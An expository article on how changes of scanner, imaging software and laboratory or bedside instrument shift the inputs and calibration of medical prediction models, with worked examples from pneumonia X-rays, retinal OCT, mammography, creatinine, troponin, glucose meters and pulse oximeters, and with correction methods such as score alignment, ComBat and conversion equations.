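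The hospital where a film was taken is a useful clue for a model meant to detect pneumonia. According to labels taken from radiologists' reports, 34.2% of the films at Mount Sinai showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at NIH. Suppose a rule ranks every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, without using any information about the lungs. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the two hospitals' films with pneumonia, and NIH supplied 80% of those without. The rule therefore has a 0.91 × 0.80 = 0.73 probability of correctly ranking a randomly chosen film with pneumonia above one without. In another 25% of pairs, both films come from the same hospital, and these ties count half. The AUROC is about 0.73 + 0.13 = 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

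A pneumonia network trained on films from Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new films from the two hospitals combined. It reached 0.805 on Mount Sinai films alone, 0.733 on NIH films alone, and 0.815 on films from Indiana. The combined figure is higher mainly because it includes comparisons between films from different hospitals.

To isolate this effect, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were split between the hospitals.

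| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, both hospitals together | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network did better on patients from the same two hospitals, and worse on patients in Indiana, the more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis. Indiana had only 39 films with pneumonia, so the figures in the last column are uncertain.

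These hospitals differed in their patients and labelling as well as their machines. Most of the Mount Sinai films were portable X-rays of inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while Indiana's patients were all outpatients. The program that labelled the Mount Sinai films was also more likely to count a possible pneumonia as a case.

A comparison within Mount Sinai comes closer to isolating the effect of the device. The wards took portable X-rays with Konica Minolta machines, and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colours, so air looked white. A neural network correctly identified the department for all 6,254 test films. Pneumonia appeared in 41.1% of the ward films and 32.8% of the emergency films. The researchers learned that the departments used different machines only afterwards, when they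 looked through the images.

Zech and colleagues did not measure how much their pneumonia model relied on this difference, but the possible effect can be calculated from the odds of pneumonia, which were 0.70 on the wards and 0.49 in the emergency department, a ratio of 1.43. If a network had fully learned that ratio and the emergency department then switched to the wards' type of machine, the predicted odds for every emergency patient would rise by 43%. A predicted risk of 33% would become 41%, even though the patients' condition had not changed. Testing the model on new patients beforehand would not have revealed the problem, because the type of machine helps predict pneumonia as long as each department keeps its own.

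Castro and colleagues give a similar hypothetical example from prostate cancer. A research group trains a model on images of mostly younger men from a powerful MRI scanner, and clinics then use the model on older men with weaker scanners. The model may have learned to predict cancer from image quality.

### A retinal scanner from another maker

The best-known measurement of how much a new scanner harms a model's performance comes from *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018). The team, mainly from the AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, built a system that reads an OCT scan and recommends an urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only. Its recommendations were wrong for 5.5% of 997 patients scanned with the hospital's usual device, made by Topcon. The two best of eight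 human experts, who also had only the scans, were wrong in 6.7% and 6.8% of cases.

For 116 patients scanned with another maker's device, the Spectralis from Heidelberg Engineering, 46.6% of the system's recommendations were wrong. The cause was visible in the map of the tissue that the system draws before it makes a recommendation. The retina looks different on a Spectralis scan, and the maps showed layers that weren't there.

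The system works in two stages:

1. A segmentation network assigns each point of the scan to one of 15 classes, which include the layers of the retina, signs of disease and image artefacts. It learned this from 877 scans, in each of which people had traced the tissue on about 3 of the 128 slices.
2. A classification network receives only this map and recommends a referral. It learned from 14,884 scans of patients for whom the right referral was known.

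To adapt the system, the team added 152 Spectralis scans with 527 traced slices to the first stage's training data and left the second stage unchanged. The error rate on the Spectralis fell to 3.4% (4 of 116 patients).

This worked because the tissue map is an estimate of Z, the true state of the eye. The first stage estimates Z from the scan, X, and the second uses that estimate to predict the referral, Y. A new scanner changes P(X | Z), which makes the first stage unreliable, but a patient with fluid under the retina needs the same referral whichever scanner recorded it. The second stage can therefore be reused, and it holds the knowledge that is hardest to collect, which is how thousands of patients' diseases turned out.

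De Fauw and colleagues also trained a single network to go directly from scan to referral, and it also had a 5.5% error rate on the Topcon device. Splitting the task therefore did not improve accuracy on the original scanner. The advantage is that adapting to a new scanner requires only traced slices, which an annotator can produce straight away. A single network would probably have needed Spectralis scans with known referral decisions, which aren't available until the patients' final diagnoses are clear.

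The 3.4% error rate does not show that the system improved, because four errors among 116 patients are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 9%. The patients may also have been easier cases, since five retina specialists who had the scans, photographs and notes made only two to four errors each.

The loss of accuracy also varied with the device. On 61 scans from a third maker's device, the Cirrus, the original system made ten errors (16.4%). After retraining with six traced scans, it made six errors (9.8%). De Fauw and colleagues also point out that the design suits only diseases that the tissue map can show. If a diagnosis depends on fine texture within a layer, the second stage never receives that information.

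### Foundation models on unfamiliar retinal scanners

Tracing 527 slices for every new device is still a lot of work. Foundation models, large networks already trained on a huge number of images, might reduce it. In *Foundation Models Permit Retinal Layer Segmentation Across OCT Devices* (2024), Morelle and Schultz found that networks built on such models traced retinal layers on unfamiliar devices significantly better than a leading convolutional network. General-purpose foundation models did better than an equally large one made for OCT.

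Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison in November 2026 with more models. They trained each one on scans from four devices and tested it on a fifth, made by Bioptigen. They also tested widefield scans, which cover the optic nerve as well as the centre of the retina. The table gives Dice scores, which measure how far the predicted and hand-drawn layers overlap; 100% is a perfect match. (On the familiar device, the reference layers came from the scanner's own software.)

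| Model | Familiar device | Unfamiliar device | Widefield scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLayNet (convolutional) | 91.5% | 69.1% | 75.5% |
| nnU-Net (convolutional) | 92.8% | 82.5% | 73.8% |
| SAM (general foundation model) | 92.6% | 84.3% | 51.1% |
| RETFound (retinal foundation model) | 92.3% | 83.3% | 55.8% |
| MIRAGE (retinal foundation model) | 91.8% | 81.8% | 54.0% |
| AA-OCTSeg (SAM and a convolutional network combined) | 92.9% | 84.0% | 77.5% |

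The models performed almost equally on the familiar device, so a test there would not have shown which of them would perform well on a new scanner. SAM did best on the unfamiliar device, as Morelle and Schultz would have predicted, but it led a good convolutional network by less than two points. MIRAGE came last of the three foundation models, although *MIRAGE* (2025) had reported that it significantly outperformed other foundation models at tracing retinal layers and lesions.

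The foundation models did far worse on the widefield scans than on scans from the unfamiliar device, even though the widefield scans came from a device in the training data. This suggests that the maker is not the whole problem. The evidence is thin, since there were only 49 widefield images and the first author, who is not a clinical expert, drew the reference layers. All the patients in the Bioptigen test had age-related macular degeneration, so that test measures the effect of the disease as well as that of the device.

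The layers of the retina always lie in the same order, whichever scanner is used, and a final step in AA-OCTSeg forces the predicted layers into that order. On the Bioptigen scans, this step cut the average error in layer position from 3.52 to 2.46 pixels.

### The ranking survives and the threshold fails

The failure was obvious with retinal scans, but a mammography model can fail on a new scanner while its AUROC stays the same. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) trained a network to detect breast cancer and chose the threshold at which sensitivity equalled specificity on scanner A. They then applied both to mammograms from three other makers' scanners.

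The AUROC held up on all three, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted. The table gives Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) before and after the correction that Roschewitz and colleagues propose. The index is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

| Scanner | Maker and country | Women | Images with cancer | Index before correction | Index after correction |
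|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (reference) | Hologic, UK | 3,221 | 2.5% | – | – |
| B | IMS Giotto, Hungary | 4,152 | 1.8% | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| C | Siemens, UK | 3,904 | 1.9% | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| D | GE Healthcare, UK | 4,115 | 1.8% | 0.644 | 0.640 |

The threshold was badly wrong on scanner B. Before correction, sensitivity and specificity added up to only about 130%. The corrected index of 0.651 corresponds to about 83% for each if they are perfectly balanced. On scanners C and D, the index hardly changed because the shift had moved sensitivity and specificity by roughly equal amounts in opposite directions. Correction restored the intended balance there but did not make the model more accurate. Scanner B was also the only one outside the UK, so differences in the women screened or in screening practice may account for part of the shift.

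A software update can have the same effect as a new machine. Roschewitz and colleagues simulated an update by sharpening images from scanner A, and the model's balance between sensitivity and specificity changed suddenly and substantially. Because the women and the machine stayed the same, this experiment isolates the effect of image processing better than their others, although a real update may do more than sharpen images.

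A similar shift can occur between two machines from the same maker, so a hospital can be affected even if it keeps its supplier. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography system on 2015–2016 mammograms of 115,973 women in the British health service. Results were similar for Hologic, GE and Siemens machines as groups. But the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on Hologic's newer Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those imaged on its older Lorad Selenia.

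When the team ran the system silently at 12 London sites in 2023, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall at the two screening services, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Its AUROC was 0.98, the same as on the older images. After about two weeks the team reset the thresholds, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Kelly and colleagues attribute the high initial rates to differences between the 2016 data used to set the original thresholds and the 2023 data. New scanners may explain part of this, but changes in the women screened may too, since the human readers' results had also shifted.

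### Matching the scores of two scanners

Roschewitz and colleagues call their correction unsupervised prediction alignment. It is a form of recalibration that needs no diagnoses from the new scanner, only the model's scores:

1. For the reference scanner, work out what share of women score below each value.
2. Do the same for recent women on the new scanner.
3. Replace each score from the new scanner with the reference score that has the same share of women below it.

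If F(s) is the share of women who score below s, the rule is:

aligned score = the value r for which F_reference(r) = F_new(s)

Suppose a hospital recalls women who score above 0.50, and the scores on its two scanners are distributed like this:

| Share of women with a lower score | Reference scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 98% | 0.80 | 0.90 |

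On the reference scanner, the hospital recalls 10% of women. On the new one, the recall threshold of 0.50 lies a quarter of the way from 0.45 (the 80th percentile) to 0.65 (the 90th), so 82.5% of women score below it and the hospital recalls 17.5%. A woman who scores 0.55 on the new scanner is halfway between 0.45 and 0.65, so 85% of women score below her. On the reference scanner, 85% of women score below 0.40, so her aligned score is 0.40 and she is no longer recalled. A score of 0.65 becomes 0.50, which returns the recall rate to 10%.

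Alignment keeps the women's scores in the same order, so it cannot change the AUROC. If a new scanner makes the model worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue, alignment won't help. It does correct the scores themselves as well as the threshold. In one example from the study, alignment reduced the calibration error on a new scanner from 0.29 to 0.14, close to the 0.13 on the reference scanner.

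The method restored the balance with images from only about 250 women on the new scanner. In the simulations with gradual changes, the researchers fitted a separate alignment for each scanner, using its previous two weeks of images, so that an update to one machine would not affect the others. The method also worked on pathology slides from two hospitals with different staining protocols. Automatic realignment is harder in a hospital, because regulators restrict changes to an approved medical device.

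### When the new site has more cancer

Alignment assumes that cancer is about as common on the new scanner as on the reference scanner. If it isn't, the method treats a real difference between patients as an effect of the machine.

Suppose a model is used to screen 10,000 women, of whom 200 (2%) have cancer, and it raises 1,000 alerts, 160 of them for women with cancer. A clinic for women with symptoms, 10% of whom have cancer, then starts using the model with an identical scanner. There is no acquisition shift, so no correction is needed. The table assumes that the model's scores follow a bell curve both among women with cancer and among women without.

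| Per 10,000 women | Screening programme | Clinic, no correction | Clinic, scores aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Alerts | 1,000 | 1,571 | 1,000 |
| Alerts for women with cancer | 160 | 800 | 665 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | about 66% |

Scores at the clinic are higher because more women there have cancer. Alignment lowers the scores until 10% of women are above the threshold again, so 135 women with cancer lose their alert. At a site with less cancer than the reference, alignment would instead raise scores and create alerts for healthy women.

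In routine screening the danger is small, because cancer is rare everywhere and the difference between rates of 1.8% and 2.5% hardly affects the distribution of scores. Roschewitz and colleagues state the assumption explicitly, and suggest resampling the reference women to match the new site's cancer rate if it is known. They advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear.

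Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026), in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, measured how much scanner differences matter, using microscope images from three scanners. Their models distinguished dividing cells (mitotic figures) from cells that only look similar. The researchers trained small networks on images from two scanners and tested them on images from the third. They report F1 scores, as the studies of automatic coding did.

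For one of the two small networks, a version of alignment that kept the share of positive cells constant came within 0.002 of the best label-free threshold correction when dividing cells were at their natural share, about 39% overall. When the researchers resampled the cells so that 20% or 60% were dividing, alignment fell behind by 0.061 to 0.083.

They also tried the opposite approach, which assumes label shift and estimates how common dividing cells are on the new scanner. It treats every change in the scores as a change in the patients, whereas alignment treats every change as an effect of the scanner. This approach failed even without resampling. On one scanner 35% of the cells were dividing, but one small network flagged only 21% because the scanner had lowered its scores. The resulting estimates were between 4% and 9%, so the correction made the network miss even more dividing cells.

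The best-performing correction uses a large foundation model, too slow for routine use, to score a few unlabelled images from the new scanner. It then shifts the small network's log-odds by the constant that makes its predictions agree best with the large model's. With one of the small networks, this raised F1 from 0.725 to 0.762, the same as a threshold chosen using the correct labels. Re-measuring the averages that the small network uses to standardise its internal signals brought F1 to 0.777. The foundation model scored 0.814. The method depends on the large model being robust to the new scanner, which a hospital would have to check.

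Another way to tell whether a shift comes from a new scanner or new patients is to measure the images. *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* argues that the evidence is in the pixels, so neither a model's results nor the file header can distinguish the two causes. If the noise and sharpness of a hospital's scans have changed, the scanner is a more likely explanation than the patients.

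### ComBat: correcting measurements

Researchers often analyse measurements taken from an image, such as the thickness of the retina, instead of the image itself. The standard way to remove scanner effects from such measurements is ComBat, which statisticians developed for gene-expression data. It describes each measurement with a formula:

y = α + βx + γ + δε

Here y is the measured value and α the overall average. The patient's known characteristics, such as age, are x, and β is their effect. The scanner adds γ to every value and stretches the remaining variation ε by a factor δ. ComBat estimates these quantities from patients on all scanners and then takes the scanner's part out:

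corrected y = (y − α − βx − γ) ÷ δ + α + βx

A scanner with few patients gives unreliable estimates of γ and δ. ComBat therefore pulls the estimates for each measurement towards the scanner's average over all measurements, assuming that the scanner affects different measurements in similar ways.

The formula has no term for disease unless someone includes the diagnosis in x. Suppose two scanners give identical readings for the same eye, healthy retinas are 270 micrometres thick, and swelling adds 40. Both scanners have the same number of patients, but doctors send most of those with swelling to scanner B. For simplicity, δ is 1.

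| | Scanner A | Scanner B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with swelling | 10% | 60% |
| Average thickness | 274 | 294 |
| Healthy retina, before and after ComBat | 270 → 280 | 270 → 260 |
| Swollen retina, before and after ComBat | 310 → 320 | 310 → 300 |

The overall average is 284 micrometres, so ComBat adds 10 to scanner A's readings and subtracts 10 from scanner B's. Healthy retinas now measure 20 micrometres thicker on scanner A than on scanner B, although the two scanners agreed perfectly before the correction. A swollen retina on scanner B measures only 20 micrometres thicker than a healthy one on scanner A, half the true difference of 40.

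With the diagnosis included in x, ComBat would correctly find no scanner effect here. This requires a diagnosis for every patient in the estimate, and at least one scanner must have measured both healthy and ill patients. If everyone on scanner B had swelling and nobody on scanner A did, no calculation could show whether a 40-micrometre difference came from the disease or the scanners. When δ is not 1, correcting a new patient's value also requires her diagnosis, which the model is supposed to predict. Scanning the same volunteers on both machines avoids these problems, since any consistent difference must come from the machines.

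### Making the images look alike

Harmonisation can also change the image before the model receives it. The simplest method is histogram matching, which adjusts an image's greys until their distribution resembles that of a reference. Prediction alignment applies the same technique to scores instead of pixels. Two 2026 studies of mammograms applied histogram matching to the breast only, ignoring the black background. *LUMINA* (2026), which introduces a collection of mammograms from several makers' scanners, reports consistent improvements across tasks and types of network. *BreastMammo and DenseMammo* (2026) found that the method helped on two collections the model had not trained on, one of them LUMINA, and worked better than blending the images' spatial frequencies.

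Like alignment, histogram matching can remove useful information along with scanner differences. Dense breast tissue looks bright on a mammogram, and it raises the risk of cancer and hides tumours. If every image has to match one reference exactly, a dense breast ends up with the same share of bright pixels as a fatty one. The gains in the two studies suggest that the method removed more scanner contrast than useful information from those images, but a model that relies heavily on density could become less accurate.

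Image translation can handle differences in texture that histogram matching can't. One network converts images from scanner B into the style of scanner A, while a second network learns to tell the converted images from real scanner A images. Training continues until the second network can no longer tell them apart. This method doesn't need images of the same patients from both scanners.

The risk arises because training rewards converted images for resembling scanner A's images as a group, including in how often they show disease. Suppose half of scanner A's patients have a tumour and none of scanner B's do. If the first network changes only the style, the second can still identify many of the real images by their tumours. Adding tumours to healthy patients' images makes the two groups harder to tell apart, so training can push the first network to do that. With the scanners reversed, training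 can push it to erase tumours. Castro and colleagues warn more generally that methods for adapting a model to a new scanner may fail or do harm when the disease is more or less common there. Choosing training images with the same mix of diagnoses from both scanners reduces the risk, but it requires diagnoses from the new scanner, and translation was meant to work without them.

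## How do laboratory and bedside instruments shift the numbers in the record?

Correcting a laboratory result for a new instrument is often easier than correcting an image, because the result is a single number. But the correction requires knowing which instrument produced the number and how its readings compare with those of the old one, and many records don't contain that information.

### What a laboratory result depends on

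A blood analyser typically mixes a sample with a reagent, measures a signal such as a change in colour, and converts the signal into a concentration by comparing it with samples of known concentration (calibrators). A different analyser may use a different chemical reaction. A new batch (lot) of reagent may react a little more strongly, and a new value for a calibrator changes every result that depends on it. The number also depends on the unit, so 5.5 millimoles of glucose per litre is the same concentration as 99 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). An analyser can't reliably measure a concentration below its detection limit, so the laboratory reports such a result only as "less than" the limit.

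Li and Plebani (2026), in *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*, add the condition of the sample to this list. They warn that a model trained on results from one platform may do worse on another, even if the test has the same name and unit.

Results can differ greatly between analysers. Cambridge University Hospitals gradually replaced five blood-count analysers with a newer version in 2021 and 2022. Kreuter, Tull and colleagues (2023), in *Dis-AE*, compared the analysers' results for variation in red blood cell size. The share of results below one value differed by 42 percentage points between analysers. The samples came from different patients, which may explain some of the gap, but the researchers had already excluded the machines reserved for emergencies. In a study of blood donors, they also saw a pronounced difference between two machines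 of the same model.

### A tenth of a milligram of creatinine

The 2021 CKD-EPI formula, which *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* gives in full, estimates kidney function (eGFR) from creatinine, age and sex. For a man with a creatinine level c above 0.9 mg/dL, it is:

eGFR = 142 × (c ÷ 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

A 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.3 has an eGFR of 63. If a new analyser reads 0.1 higher, his creatinine is recorded as 1.4 and his eGFR as 58, below the diagnostic threshold of 60. Doctors normally diagnose chronic kidney disease only if the low value persists for three months. Repeating the test can catch a single bad measurement, but it won't reveal the analyser's shift if the second sample goes through the same analyser.

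Creatinine results can realistically differ by 0.1 mg/dL between laboratory methods. Laboratories use either the Jaffe method, an old colour reaction that other substances in the blood can disturb, or a more specific enzymatic test. Kaya, Quast and colleagues (2026), in *Creatinine assay interferences compromises MELD accuracy and may bias liver allocation*, compared both with a reference method in 32 patient samples. The Jaffe results were too high by 7.2% plus a constant 0.06 mg/dL. The enzymatic results were too low by a constant 0.08 mg/dL but otherwise within 1%. At a true creatinine of 1.3 mg/dL, the Jaffe method would therefore give about 1.45 and the enzymatic test about 1.2. The samples covered a wide range of bilirubin, a yellow pigment that disturbs the Jaffe reaction, so the gap is probably smaller in people with healthy livers.

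### A risk score for liver patients

Creatinine is also an input to the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), a score that predicts short-term death and helps determine who gets a donor liver. Its other inputs are bilirubin and INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots. Patients with failing livers have high bilirubin, which makes the Jaffe method of measuring creatinine least reliable in the patients who most need an accurate score.

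*Impact of Different Creatinine Measurement Methods on Liver Transplant Allocation* compares two methods of measuring creatinine, using both on the same day for each of 1,013 fresh samples from transplant candidates. The choice of method changed the allocation score in 17.6% of samples, usually by one point and by at most four. Differences were more common above a score of 20, the range in which most transplants take place.

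Kaya and colleagues corrected the creatinine values behind 251,637 past MELD scores from 12 American transplant centres that measured creatinine with the Jaffe method. Depending on the version of MELD, 11% to 14% of the scores changed, by no more than two points. At a German hospital, 8% to 12% of scores changed.

It is less certain whether the corrected scores predict death better. Among German patients who died, those whose original MELD score had been too high survived an average of 58 of the first 90 days, compared with 44 for those whose score stayed the same after correction. In the American data, the averages were 67 and 66 days. A comparison limited to patients who died also can't show how well a score identifies who will die.

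INR also varies with the reagent used. According to *Challenges in PT/INR harmonization across the total testing process*, differences of 0.2 to 0.3 can alter the MELD score. In the original formula, a rise in INR from 1.5 to 1.7 adds 1.4 points before rounding.

The registry of American transplant patients doesn't record which method was used to measure creatinine, because no rule requires centres to report it. Kaya and colleagues had this information for 42 centres and contacted 21 more, of which 29% replied. Someone with only the registry data can't tell which scores need correcting.

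### High-sensitivity troponin

Troponin is a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, and doctors use it to diagnose heart attacks. Over the past 15 years or so, many hospitals have replaced conventional troponin tests with high-sensitivity ones that detect much smaller amounts. The unit often changes with the test. At Brigham Health in Massachusetts, according to *Practice pattern of use of high sensitivity troponin in the outpatient settings*, the old cutoff was 0.01 nanograms per millilitre, which equals 10 nanograms per litre. The new cutoffs are 10 nanograms per litre for women and 15 for men. A model built for the old unit would treat an unconverted new result as a thousand times higher than it is.

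*High-Sensitivity Troponin T Testing* (Zachoval, Dolscheid-Pommerich and colleagues, 2020) compared the same seven months of the year before and after a German university hospital switched to the high-sensitivity test. The study excluded the type of heart attack that is obvious on an electrocardiogram.

| | Conventional test, 2016–2017 | High-sensitivity test, 2017–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a troponin test | 9,065 | 8,960 |
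| Result above the cutoff | 20.1% | 46.8% |
| Result below the detection limit | 76.9% | 15.6% |
| Repeat test | 34.7% | 39.1% |
| Coded heart attack | 10.1% | 6.2% |
| Died in hospital | 5.5% | 5.5% |

The number of positive results more than doubled while the number of deaths stayed the same. Even if every patient who died had tested positive, the death rate among positive patients was at most 27% before the change and 12% after it. A model that gives "troponin above the cutoff" the same weight after the change would therefore probably overestimate the risk of death.

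The fall in coded heart attacks is more surprising. Zachoval and colleagues suspect that doctors began to dismiss mildly raised results. They also note that the German edition of ICD-10 had no code for type 2 heart attacks, in which the heart lacks oxygen for reasons other than a suddenly blocked artery. At other hospitals, *Widespread Introduction of a High-Sensitivity Troponin Assay* found about 8% more heart muscle injury after a similar change but no change in heart attack diagnoses. A model of coded heart attacks could therefore need a different correction at each hospital.

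Doctors may also change whom they test. Hodgson, Kunze and colleagues (2022) found in *Adoption of High-sensitivity Troponin Testing and Emergency Physician Ordering Behavior* that the share of visits with a troponin order fell from 28.3% to 22% in the emergency department of the Mayo Clinic in Arizona. The drop was about three times as large among patients the hospital admitted as among those it sent home. Such a shift would change the inputs to a model that uses whether a test was ordered, even if the model did not use the result.

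A better test can also change patients' outcomes. *Implementation of a high sensitivity cardiac troponin I assay* covers 48,282 patients at ten Scottish hospitals, including 1,771 whose heart injury only the new test detected. Among these 1,771, 63.0% of those tested before doctors could see the new results had a heart attack or died within five years, compared with 53.9% of those tested afterwards. If better treatment explains the difference, the same troponin level now carries a lower risk, so there is conditional shift as well as a change in measurement.

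### Glucose meters and pulse oximeters

Hospitals measure glucose both in the laboratory and at the bedside, where a nurse uses a meter to test a drop of blood from the patient's finger. The meters are less exact. ISO 15197, the international standard for home meters, allows up to 5% of readings to differ from the laboratory value by more than 15%, or by more than 15 mg/dL if that value is below 100 mg/dL. A particular meter may do better or worse.

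Databases often store laboratory and bedside results separately, but researchers may merge them. Nestor and colleagues used expert-defined concepts that protected their models from a change of record software, but these concepts combined fingerstick, serum and whole-blood glucose into one input. Suppose a hospital's bedside meters read 10 mg/dL higher than its laboratory. If the share of fingerstick results rises from 40% to 80%, the average recorded glucose rises by 4 mg/dL even though patients' actual glucose has not changed.

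Random error matters too, even if the meter is right on average. Suppose patients' true glucose has a standard deviation of 40 mg/dL, the meter's error has one of 20, and both follow a bell curve. The share of the variation in readings that comes from the patients is:

40² ÷ (40² + 20²) = 0.8

When a patient's reading is 100 mg/dL above average, her true value is then, on average, only 80 above. A model trained on exact laboratory values treats her as 100 above, so its high predictions are too high and its low ones too low. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) used this kind of reasoning and simulations to study models whose inputs are measured differently after development, in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*.

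A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger and estimates blood oxygen from how much the blood absorbs. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and many devices overestimate oxygen in people with dark skin. In a 2020 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings at the University of Michigan with blood samples taken within minutes. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, the true value was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% from White patients. The meaning of a reading therefore depends on the patient as well as the device, and a model that uses only the reading will tend to underestimate the danger for Black patients.

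Manufacturers are now changing pulse oximeters. In June 2026 Medtronic announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared its redesigned signal processing, which is meant to give consistent readings across skin tones. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports an error of 1.6% across diverse skin tones for a new Philips sensor. This figure is a root mean square that combines consistent and random error for all subjects, so it doesn't rule out a difference between groups. If a device had no consistent error in half of its test subjects, read 2 points too high in the other half, and had a random error of 0.8 points in both, its overall error would also be 1.6 points.

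Even a more accurate oximeter can cause a shift. If readings for patients with dark skin fall to their true level, those patients will appear to have got worse in the data fed to a model trained on the old readings.

### What happens to prediction models

The effect of a new instrument on measurements is much better documented than its effect on models. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, an October 2026 review, found that researchers test models across different analytical systems less often than within one institution. Van Calster and colleagues expect different test kits and equipment to harm calibration in particular.

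In *Superior precision of clinical predictions after CD3-relativisation to align flow cytometry data*, Glehr, Kronenberg and colleagues (2026) split blood samples and ran them on two different flow cytometers, which measure how brightly labelled antibodies glow on single cells. Their models used immune cell measurements to predict whether a person had antibodies to cytomegalovirus, a common infection. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95 across instruments, but the predicted probabilities for the same blood differed and were usually less extreme on the machine the models had not been trained on. The mammography models behaved similarly on new scanners.

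*Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to predict antibiotic resistance from the protein masses that a mass spectrometer recorded from *Klebsiella* bacteria at a Chinese hospital. The AUROC was 0.83 on later samples from the same hospital, but between 0.45 and 0.54 on data from three other makes of instrument, about the same as guessing. The other data also came from different bacterial populations, so the effect of the instrument can't be separated from that of the bacteria. Some of the data used a different definition of resistance too, but this can't explain the whole drop, because the AUROC was only 0.54 in the one comparison that, like the original, separated resistant from susceptible bacteria.

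### Paired samples and conversion equations

The most direct way to compare two instruments is to run the same samples on both. *High-sensitivity troponin in the evaluation of patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome* reports that hospitals in the Scottish troponin trial ran the old and new tests in parallel for 6 to 12 months and hid the new results from doctors. Comparing average results before and after a change of instrument is less reliable, because doctors may have started to test different patients, as they did in Arizona.

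If the relationship is a straight line, the laboratory can fit:

new reading = a + b × old reading

The input to a model trained on old readings should then be (new reading − a) ÷ b. For the lactate analyser that read 0.4 too high, a is 0.4 and b is 1. Ordinary regression distorts b because it treats the old readings as exact. Laboratories therefore often use Deming regression, which allows for error in both instruments.

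Creatinine needs a more complicated equation because the error depends on bilirubin. Kaya and colleagues prepared 396 mixtures with known amounts of both substances and fitted this correction for their Jaffe test, where J is the measured creatinine and B the measured bilirubin, both in mg/dL:

corrected creatinine = 0.0115 − 0.0120B + 0.00025B² + 1.0390J − 0.0294J²

For a patient with a creatinine of 2.0 and a bilirubin of 10, the correction lowers the creatinine to 1.88 and the original MELD score by 0.6 points before rounding. In the 32 patient samples, the correction cut the proportional error from 7.2% to 0.3%, but the constant error of about 0.06 mg/dL remained.

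Some instruments allow a correction without paired samples. Glehr and colleagues used CD3, a protein that T cells carry in similar amounts in most people, as a reference within each person's blood. For each colour channel, they measured the typical brightness of cells without CD3 (m) and with it (M), and rescaled every other reading x:

rescaled reading = 10,000 × (x − m) ÷ (M − m)

Subtracting m removes a constant offset, and dividing by M − m removes a difference in sensitivity. Agreement between the two cytometers' predictions for cytomegalovirus rose from 0.87–0.91 to at least 0.96, where 1 is perfect.

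Kreuter and colleagues trained a neural network to compress blood counts so that a second network could not identify which analyser had produced them. On data from a separate donor study, this reduced a measure of the difference between analysers from 0.89 to 0.31, where 0 means no difference. However, about 20% of training runs gave unsatisfactory results, and the test tasks, such as predicting a donor's sex, had little clinical use.

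A hospital can estimate how much changing an instrument would harm a model's predictions before making the change. Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, propose simulating the expected change in measurement, and demonstrate the method on body mass index in a diabetes risk model.

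### When a conversion cannot work

A conversion equation cannot recover information that the old instrument never recorded. At the German hospital, 77% of the conventional troponin results were below the detection limit, and the record does not show where those patients would have fallen on the new scale. Converting new results to the old scale is easier, since a laboratory can relabel low results from a sensitive test as "below the limit". In this case the conversion would still be approximate, because the old test measured troponin I and the new one measured troponin T, which are different proteins.

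A conversion also fails if the record lacks information it needs. The creatinine equation, for example, cannot be used for a patient without a bilirubin result. An equation cannot remove random error either, so converted fingerstick readings remain noisier than laboratory ones.

An equation that corrects one version of a test may be wrong for another. Kaya and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which bilirubin lowered Jaffe readings at creatinine levels up to 2 mg/dL and raised them at higher levels. They could not confirm that all 12 American centres used the same version of the Jaffe test as their own laboratory, so the corrected American scores are less certain than the German ones.

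### Traceability and device identifiers

Traceability reduces the need for conversions between individual machines. A result is traceable if a documented chain of calibrations links it to a common reference, such as a certified sample of pure creatinine. Each calibration in the chain adds some uncertainty. Li and Plebani explain that when a test has no complete reference system, laboratories can only harmonise their methods, or bring them into closer agreement with each other. Traceability doesn't prevent interference, since a well-calibrated Jaffe test can still react to bilirubin.

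They recommend that a model's documentation name each test's unit, measurement procedure, platform, calibration status and reference interval. To convert results, a hospital would also need to store a device identifier with each one, and preferably the reagent lot, so that an analyst could find the date of a change and apply the right equation.

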